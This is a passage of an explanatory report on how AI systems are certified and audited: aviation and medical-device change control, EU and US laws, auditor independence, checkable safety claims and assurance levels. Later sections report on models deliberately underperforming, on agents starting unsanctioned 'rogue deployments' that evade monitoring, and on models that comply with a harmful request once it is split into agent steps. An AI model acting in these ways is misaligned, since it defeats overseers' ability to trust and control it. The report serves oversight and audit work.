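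The FAA says that the newest standards for collision-avoidance equipment, known as ACAS X, use risk models developed with the help of machine learning. ACAS X would therefore count as a "learned system" if the term covers any system built with that help. But it looks up its advice in fixed tables, which engineers can inspect and test much more easily than a large network.

Researchers are also looking beyond the limit at level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies Overarching Properties to a learned system with the highest rating. This approach replaces a fixed list of objectives with the developer's argument that the system's defined behaviour is what people wanted, that the system implements it correctly, and that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety. Using the runway system as a test case for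 the method doesn't amount to approval.

### Approving changes in advance

Medicine has much more experience with approved learned systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Most of them do one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan.

Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed another route, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make them without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts.

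The first describes each planned change, such as retraining the model to improve its accuracy or extending it to images from another scanner. It also states whether the software will make the change automatically and whether every copy of the device will receive the same version of it.

The second part is the protocol for carrying out the changes. It describes how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria for the tests in advance. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

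The last part is an impact assessment, which compares the changed device with the original, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and covers how the changes might interact. The device's intended use must stay the same. A change that falls outside the plan or departs from the protocol will often need a new application.

One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before the law changed. The software tells users how to move an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. In one of the studies the FDA reviewed, eight nurses who weren't ultrasound experts used it to take images, and five cardiologists judged the quality. In its January 2021 action plan, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. The special requirements for this type of device include a protocol for future changes that sets out the measures, acceptance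 criteria and methods of analysis for testing them.

If the hospital assistant counted as a medical device, its developer could use a plan like this for the second chip family and the quantised version. The plan might specify how to sample test requests and require convincing evidence that the dangerous-dose rate is below 1 in 10,000 before either change goes live. The successor model would be harder to include, because the FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough to verify and validate.

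### Cars

Carmakers have had a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on deriving safety requirements for an AI component, managing its data, and monitoring it on the road. ISO can issue a "publicly available specification" like this one faster and with less consensus than a full standard. ISO 22440, a broader document on functional safety and AI, was still a draft in June, when ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) listed it.

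UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the argument must address, but doesn't prescribe technologies or set a pass mark for driving performance. The manufacturer must also revise the argument when something changes and, once the vehicles are on the road, track measurements that could show it to be wrong. The standard's flexibility would suit a language model, but it makes the result depend heavily on how critically the assessor reads the argument.

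### Why regulators want frozen models

EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service, and the draft ED-324/ARP6983 also excludes them. The basic reason is that test results apply only to the weights the applicant tested. If every aircraft kept learning from its own flights, the fleet would soon contain hundreds of different models, none identical to the one that passed. An investigator would also need to recover the exact weights an aircraft had at the time of an accident.

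The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, from "learning" AI, which adapts in its operating environment. Aviation law relies on a designer who is responsible for the design, and this becomes difficult if the design changes after release.

Developers object to freezing models mainly because conditions can change while the model stays the same. An airport may repaint its runway markings, or a hospital may start using a new drug. EASA calls this problem model drift and wants developers to watch for it. Freezing also delays improvements. If a developer fixes a dangerous error, users keep the faulty version until the new one is approved, so strict change control could be less safe in some cases. The FDA's plans are partly meant to address this.

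A related complaint is that certification accounts for the harm a system might cause but not the harm it might prevent. According to mefby, EASA's latest draft would let a system with a demonstrated "net safety benefit" drop one assurance level, unless its failure could be catastrophic.

Not every developer wants continuous learning. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an account of an industry discussion, reports that learning in certified aircraft "stops long before installation". Developers can still train a better model to replace a frozen one, and most of the practical dispute is about how much evidence the replacement needs.

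### What would work for a language model

The rules about implementation and change carry over best. An auditor of the hospital assistant could require identified versions, independent test data, tolerances fixed in advance, and new tests on each chip family. A change control plan also makes sense for a text generator, as long as its acceptance tests can detect the rare errors that matter. None of these methods requires understanding what individual weights do.

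The methods for describing operating conditions are harder to transfer. A tester can list drugs, doses, ages and levels of kidney function, and test every pair. But nurses can phrase the same question in too many ways to list, with abbreviations, spelling mistakes and half-relevant details, and wording has no obvious range to test. It is also hard to define a small change to the input. Adding a little noise to a photograph rarely changes what it shows, but changing "mg" to "mcg" in a question cuts the dose to a thousandth.

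EASA's rules for bought-in models show how much the framework depends on a narrow task. The applicant has to identify any functions it won't use and prepare to deactivate them. A general-purpose language model used to answer questions about medication can also translate poetry and write computer code, and no one knows how to fully remove those abilities without damaging its knowledge of medicines. The developer could block requests unrelated to medication, but the other abilities would remain in the weights. The developer would also struggle to prove that its test questions were absent from the model's training data, unless the supplier let someone check.

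This makes it more realistic to certify the assistant for medication questions than to certify the underlying model for everything it can do. The nurse makes the final decision, which may help under EASA's levels, but EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough and expects evidence that the person's role is realistic.

Freezing the weights also fixes less of a language model assistant's behaviour than of a runway-finding camera's. The assistant's answers may still change because the drug database it searches has a new entry or because its harness has saved notes from earlier conversations. An assistant that uses such notes adapts to its environment without retraining, much as the FAA's definition of "learning" AI describes. A useful freeze would have to cover the harness and its memory, with separate rules for updating the database.

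## Who may check AI systems today, and under what laws and standards

An auditor would need authority to make the hospital's developer freeze its harness or hand over the weights for testing. Medical-device regulators may already have that authority. If the developer sells the assistant as a tool for treatment decisions, European device law will generally require an outside assessor, and the FDA may claim jurisdiction over it in the United States. Many of the duties in laws written specifically for AI haven't started or are voluntary, and the American laws mostly concern disasters much larger than one patient's overdose.

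### Europe: most providers check themselves

Under the AI Act, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Article 43 requires providers to do this assessment themselves for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers. They check their own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration, and put the CE mark on the system. An externally assessed system carries the same mark, with the assessor's number beside it.

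The external assessors, called notified bodies, are organisations, often private companies, designated by a member state. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need a notified body, and their providers can usually avoid using one by fully applying the official standards, if they exist. AI in a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's procedure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that this doesn't automatically require a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on standards instead if the product's law allows it.

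Which rules apply to the hospital assistant depends largely on how the developer describes its purpose. If it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act. But answering staff questions about medication isn't on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, so an assistant not covered by device law, perhaps because it is described as a general reference tool, would probably not be covered by the high-risk rules either.

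The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), also changed when the high-risk requirements apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that has a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without new certification until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may not last long for an assistant whose developer keeps replacing the model.

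The main reasons lawmakers gave for the delay were that the standards and the national authorities were late. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the first to reach public consultation, a draft on quality management called prEN 18286, did so in October 2025. Without such standards, each provider and each notified body has to decide for itself what "perform consistently" means, and two of them could reach different answers about the same quantised model.

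The Omnibus lets notified bodies already approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after it enters into force. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin, so by then a body will need its own designation under the AI Act. The designation will specify which products and types of AI technology the body is competent to assess.

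Companies that make general-purpose models, like the one the hospital assistant is built on, have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models and commits signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A company can skip this if it shows that its model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The chapter covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons, so an evaluator working under it would have no reason to ask about morphine doses. Companies may rely on the code to show that they meet their duties, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

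### American states: disclosure first, audits later

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. It recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which the law covers.

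Other states have gone further towards audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws passed in 2026:

- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.
- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.
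- Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

The Coalition campaigns for such laws. It suggested wording for the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, so it is partly judging its own work when it says they lay a foundation. Of these laws, only the Illinois one requires developers to hire an auditor. A system that changes as often as the hospital assistant could go through sixty configurations between yearly audits.

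### Washington: voluntary testing and a voluntary accord

The federal government has relied on cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as, on its face, a cybersecurity measure. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, so that the government can look for national security risks. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that developers are free to decline.

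Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework. In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and other advocates were still asking for the text. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether anyone checks it again when it changes.

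On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: companies should run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

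Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a narrow task for the external auditor, who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If the hospital's developer had intended its filter to catch only doses above twice the maximum, the filter could pass the audit even if smaller overdoses it let through had harmed patients.

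### The federal proposal to license verifiers

The most detailed American plan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft, not law, from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would create licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations, supervised by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body.

To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage. Audits would follow every six months, although one clause is written as if they were yearly. The auditor could demand access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report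 would have to describe any significant limits on that access.

Under the draft, an auditor would have seven days to tell the Center if new information or a material change to a model invalidates an earlier finding. The Center would have to revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods had become obsolete, or whose approved models turned out not to be safe enough.

The draft's standard for "safe enough" is its weak point because it requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but gives no number for either. Two honest auditors could disagree about the same evidence because one expects more benefit from the model. "Catastrophic" means harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and only through listed routes such as weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or a model that evades control. The hospital assistant could therefore exceed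 its dose limit many times over and still fall outside what these auditors check.

The draft sets fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. That is nearly three-quarters of a day's revenue for the smallest company covered, but less than 1% for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year. The scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, leaving perhaps two years of audits.

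| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Law; requirements apply from 2 December 2027 | The provider, or a notified body for some biometric systems | The Act's requirements |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Law; requirements apply from 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's law requires, often a notified body | The Act's requirements and the product's own |
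| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Large-scale risks of the most capable models |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | State officials, using companies' reports | Published safety practices and incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Independent auditor, every year | How the developer manages catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; standards still to be written | Registered auditors | Depends on the standards |
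| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; orders a study | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary for developers | Federal government | National security risks before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor chosen by the company | Whether controls work as intended |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Federally licensed verifiers | Catastrophic risk and compliance |

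### Accreditation, or checking the checkers

The accord sets no criteria for who counts as an auditor, so two signatories could both keep their promise with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the White House required it, but the accord does leave this gap.

Established industries rely on accreditation, in which a body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial, and returns regularly to check that it still is. Each EU country has only one accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the firms it accredits. Britain's accreditation body is UKAS.

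Accreditation covers specific activities, and separate international standards apply to laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025), product certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065) and management system certifiers (ISO/IEC 17021-1). UKAS accreditation to certify companies' management systems does not show that a firm can test a language model. The hospital's purchasing officer should therefore ask which activities the auditor's accreditation covers.

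Accrediting laboratories to test AI behaviour may be difficult, because an accreditor needs a defined method to compare a laboratory's work with. Chemists have agreed on ways to measure lead in water, but in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, CDT (2026), a Washington policy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure.

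### Certifying a company or certifying what it makes

Much of what companies now advertise as AI certification is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in December 2023. It covers the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company handles its AI. An auditor looks, for example, for a risk assessment, named people in charge, incident records and regular management reviews. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit from an auditor each year.

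The developer of the hospital's assistant could earn this certificate honestly even if the assistant were dangerous. The auditor would check that the developer had considered wrong doses, assigned someone to deal with them and measured its progress. An assistant that gave a dangerous dose once in 500 requests would not necessarily fail the audit, because the standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. Certifying the assistant itself would require a fixed configuration, a stated maximum rate of dangerous doses and a test against that rate.

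Confusing the two has done harm before. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. TÜV's visits didn't reveal the fraud, and hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered it in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body in TÜV's position had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants unless it had signs that something was wrong. European device law now requires surprise audits at least once every five years.

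A management certificate still has some value. A good management audit should reveal when a developer lacks configuration control. The certificate is also evidence about whether the developer will notice and fix problems, which a one-off product test can't provide.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing behaviour. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Besides reviewing documents, testers attack the agent to try to make it leak data, invent facts, produce harmful output or use its tools without permission. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer it together with SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security controls, and that it includes retesting every quarter. With ten harness updates a year, the hospital assistant would go through two or three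 between tests. Resisting a standard set of attacks also isn't enough to show that an agent's dangerous-dose rate is below 1 in 10,000, because that claim needs tests designed for it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard and sells insurance for agents that meet it. This gives it an interest in seeing many companies pass, but also a reason not to pass bad ones.

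### Who should do the checking

Proposals differ mainly over whom to trust to assess AI systems. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes separate plans for competing private verifiers, a single independent testing organisation, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

People who favour licensed private verifiers argue that government can set the goal while specialists compete to find better tests. They add that a verifier can change its methods in a week, whereas rules written in law would soon be out of date. But verifiers are paid by the companies they judge. Threatening to revoke a verifier's licence helps only if the regulator can recognise a bad audit, and the clearest evidence of one may be an accident that the audit should have prevented.

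A government body has no clients to lose, and it can use secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission will be responsible for assessing systems that need outside assessment and are built on a general-purpose model from the same company, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. But governments can be secretive too, as the unpublished American framework shows. They also often lack staff, so they may leave much of the checking to the company, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

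Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House prefers the AI industry to police itself. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Trump is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but has not said who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

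Another option is to leave auditing to private firms and set up a public body to inspect them, as the United States does for financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's false accounts, as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But the case also suggests that the risk to a firm's reputation is not enough to keep it honest, since Andersen had a famous name to protect and approved the accounts anyway. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board that registers accounting firms, inspects their audits and can punish them. California's register of AI auditors is a small step toward such a system.

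An insurer that misjudges the hospital assistant pays for the mistake, whereas under the House draft a licensed verifier would be almost immune. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. The case for immunity is that nobody would audit frontier models if one failure could bankrupt the auditor. Fire insurers set a good precedent for involving insurers when they backed the American laboratory now called UL, founded in 1894, which tested electrical products because faulty ones burned down insured buildings.

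But insurers care about the losses they cover, and only up to the policy's limit. They also depend on customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose 500 hospitals the size of the one in the example use the same assistant. At the permitted rate, they would receive a total of about 100 dangerous answers a day. An update that raised the rate to 1 in 3,700 would increase that total to about 270, and it would affect every hospital on the same day. Some insurers would rather avoid such risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to catastrophes, and the hospital's case lies somewhere between the two.

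### Money, shopping around and a shortage of experts

Under any private model, the audited company will probably choose and pay its auditor. Auditors defend this arrangement by saying that accountants have worked this way for generations under professional rules. Desai argues that assessors have to demonstrate their independence, and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of their work.

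Evidence from outside AI suggests that requiring audits by law may not be enough to make them accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment there that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the limit, even when it was higher. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

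The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. A chimney is also easier to recheck than an AI system that the developer may have updated since the first check. The experiment is still a strong argument for assigning auditors, whereas the House draft has each developer hire its own.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but some people are still suspicious of it. Curi reports that critics object to METR's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has long worried about AI. They also point out that someone who led an outside investigation of an OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replies that he joined the board after the investigation had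 finished.

A company that chooses its auditor can also shop around for a lenient one. To limit this, the AI Act requires a provider applying to a notified body to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another, and requires notified bodies to tell each other about the certificates they refuse. American companies listed on the stock market have to announce when they change financial auditors and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. Neither rule stops a company from asking around informally first. A company can also seek an audit with a narrow scope, which even a strict auditor could complete without checking much. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but according to CDT it seems to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave.

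The shortage of experts makes this harder. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have worked at the companies that build them, or have friends there. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees are well placed to judge what a model can do. Requiring people to wait before auditing a former employer would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also temporarily exclude some of the best people.

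Desai would have specialists in model behaviour work with professional auditors, because neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. A team checking the hospital assistant would also need a clinical pharmacist, because neither group can reliably tell a dangerous dose from an unusual one.

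## Writing a claim that can be checked, and getting the access to check it

An auditor can't check the statement "the assistant is safe", because no test result would contradict it. The hospital developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous doses is better because it contains a number. But the developer and the auditor could still disagree about what counts as a dangerous dose, which requests to test, or how soon the result goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend settling the questions, measures and pass criteria before anyone knows the results. Once the results are known, each side would know which definitions suit it.

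### The six parts of a claim

A complete claim specifies the harmful event, the operating conditions, the numerical bound, the confidence, the configurations covered and the period of validity. For the hospital assistant, it might look like this:

| Part | Wording for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Harmful event | The answer recommends a dose that would probably cause serious harm if a nurse gave it as written. Two clinical pharmacists judge each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. |
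| Operating conditions | Ward staff type questions in English about medication for adult inpatients. The test uses the same mix of questions that staff really ask, including abbreviations and spelling mistakes. |
| Numerical bound | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these requests lead to the harmful event. |
| Confidence | 95%. An assistant at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. |
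| Configurations | The current model and its quantised version, each on both chip families, with one named version of the harness. Each of the four must meet the bound by itself. |
| Period of validity | Six months, or until someone changes the weights, number format, chips, serving software or harness, or other wards start using the assistant. |

Defining the harmful event takes the most work. The pharmacists need rules for awkward cases, such as an answer that gives the right dose but omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. They also shouldn't know which configuration produced an answer, in case they judge the quantised version more harshly.

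The 95% confidence figure means that an assistant that ought to fail would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the assistant has a 95% chance of being safe. Reaching that confidence here takes about 30,000 test requests, even if none of them goes wrong.

A single bound can also hide a high rate of dangerous doses in a small group of patients. If 2% of requests concern patients with failing kidneys, the assistant could give a dangerous dose in 1 in 250 of those requests and still meet the overall bound, as long as its rate for everyone else was no higher than 1 in 50,000. A careful auditor would ask for a separate bound for these patients.

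### Three claims that sound similar

The claim "In testing, the assistant gave no dangerous doses" may be true, but it includes neither a bound nor a confidence level. If the developer tried only 1,000 requests, an assistant whose rate of dangerous answers was ten times the limit would still have a 37% chance of giving none. The developer could also run several small tests and report only one that went well.

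Suppose the developer says instead that "fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages lead to a dangerous dose". This claim has a bound, but it counts messages of every kind. If nine in ten are things like "thanks" or "make that shorter", the assistant could be giving a dangerous answer to nearly 1 in 1,000 questions about medication. The developer could make the figure look even better by encouraging staff to chat with the assistant.

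A developer could also claim that "across all our deployed versions, the rate is below 1 in 10,000". Suppose the quantised version handles a tenth of requests, during busy periods, and gives a dangerous dose in 1 in 2,000 of them, while the full version does so in 1 in 20,000. The average is just under the limit, but nurses working in busy periods face five times the permitted rate. The claim also has no expiry date, so the developer could keep quoting it after replacing both versions.

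OpenAI says in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the most useful reports state which claim the test setup, including the harness, was designed to examine.

### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor who can only send requests and read the answers can estimate the rate of dangerous doses, which is most of what the hospital wants to know. To do this, the auditor needs the developer to allow enough requests and has to trust the developer about which configuration answered them. Brundage and colleagues report that in late 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had only the same access as ordinary users.

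Access to the model's probabilities helps auditors assess rare errors. In the simplified example where the assistant can write only "5 mg" or "50 mg", an auditor would need about 10,000 runs to see the dangerous answer once on average, but could calculate its probability from the logits of a single run. Real answers are harder because the assistant can recommend the same overdose in many ways, and the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. The logits are probably more useful for finding requests where a dangerous answer was almost as likely as the top answer, so that testers can concentrate on those.

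Auditors also learn a lot by testing the model with its safeguards off. Suppose the model on its own gives a dangerous dose in 1 in 600 requests, and a filter catches 95% of these. A dangerous dose then reaches the user in 1 in 12,000 requests, so the assistant passes. If an update cut the filter's catch rate to 90%, the figure would rise to 1 in 6,000 and the assistant would fail. An auditor who had tested only the complete assistant wouldn't know how much its safety depended on the filter.

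An auditor with the model's weights can retrain it slightly to find abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, or examine its internal calculations for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Neither method directly measures the failure rate, so the auditor of the hospital assistant would still have to run the test requests.

Logs, staff interviews and compute records help to establish whether the test covered the right models and reflected how they are used in practice. The hospital's logs would show what nurses really ask and how often the quantised version answers. Interviews might reveal that engineers routinely skip a check the developer's documents call mandatory. A large block of unexplained chip use in the compute records could mean that the company trained or ran a model the auditor didn't know about.

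Without this wider access, an auditor can assess one part of a company accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might check a company's flagship product but miss a riskier model that its own staff use, or test a secure public service while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. Safe components can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but comply when the request is split into small steps within an agent.

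### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company's safeguards are terrible. Audits at the lower levels are meant to catch mistakes, and audits at the higher levels are meant to catch lies as well. The costs are loose estimates, and the forecasts for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

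| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs, logits and written reasoning of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of several systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records; staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
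| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including weights; all relevant staff, records and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of chips and buildings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team runs its own private tests, carries out limited attacks on the system and interviews a few key people. It might report finding no evidence, in three weeks, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion is weak by the standard of the six-part claim because it has no bound or confidence level. The team takes the company's word for most things, so it would miss undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment, and abilities that only a skilled tester could bring out.

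AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They read records of past decisions and ask staff whether the records are accurate. They would typically conclude that they reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its own release rules. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not secret training runs, sophisticated fraud or problems in areas the auditors didn't sample.

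An AAL-3 auditor can look at anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring checks for changes in behaviour and unreported training, and someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. The auditor could then state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. The audit could still be undermined by problems such as tampered chips, compromised monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties. Brundage and colleagues say that a very suspicious reader still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extremely high.

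AAL-4 is for that reader. It borrows from arms control and could be used, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China. Several separately chosen teams make surprise inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could determine whether a company had obeyed limits on retraining its models for dangerous purposes, even if it had tried to cheat, but they could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

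The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of its authors work for METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from the proposal.

The levels apply to companies that develop frontier models, so even an AAL-4 audit of one wouldn't show the hospital how often its assistant recommends a dangerous dose. Such an audit could still matter if the hospital's developer bought its model from a frontier company, because Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the developer would be fully credible only if someone had audited the original model too. Starting again after every change would also be too expensive, since sixty AAL-1 audits, one for each of the year's configurations, would cost between $18 million and $36 million.

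### What auditors had managed by late 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read Anthropic's unredacted argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, and agreed with it. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, however, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

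In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring. The companies had no right to veto the report, but any of them could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

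The deepest access so far came that autumn, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

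METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with the same access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only published documents would struggle to raise this kind of disagreement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment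 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

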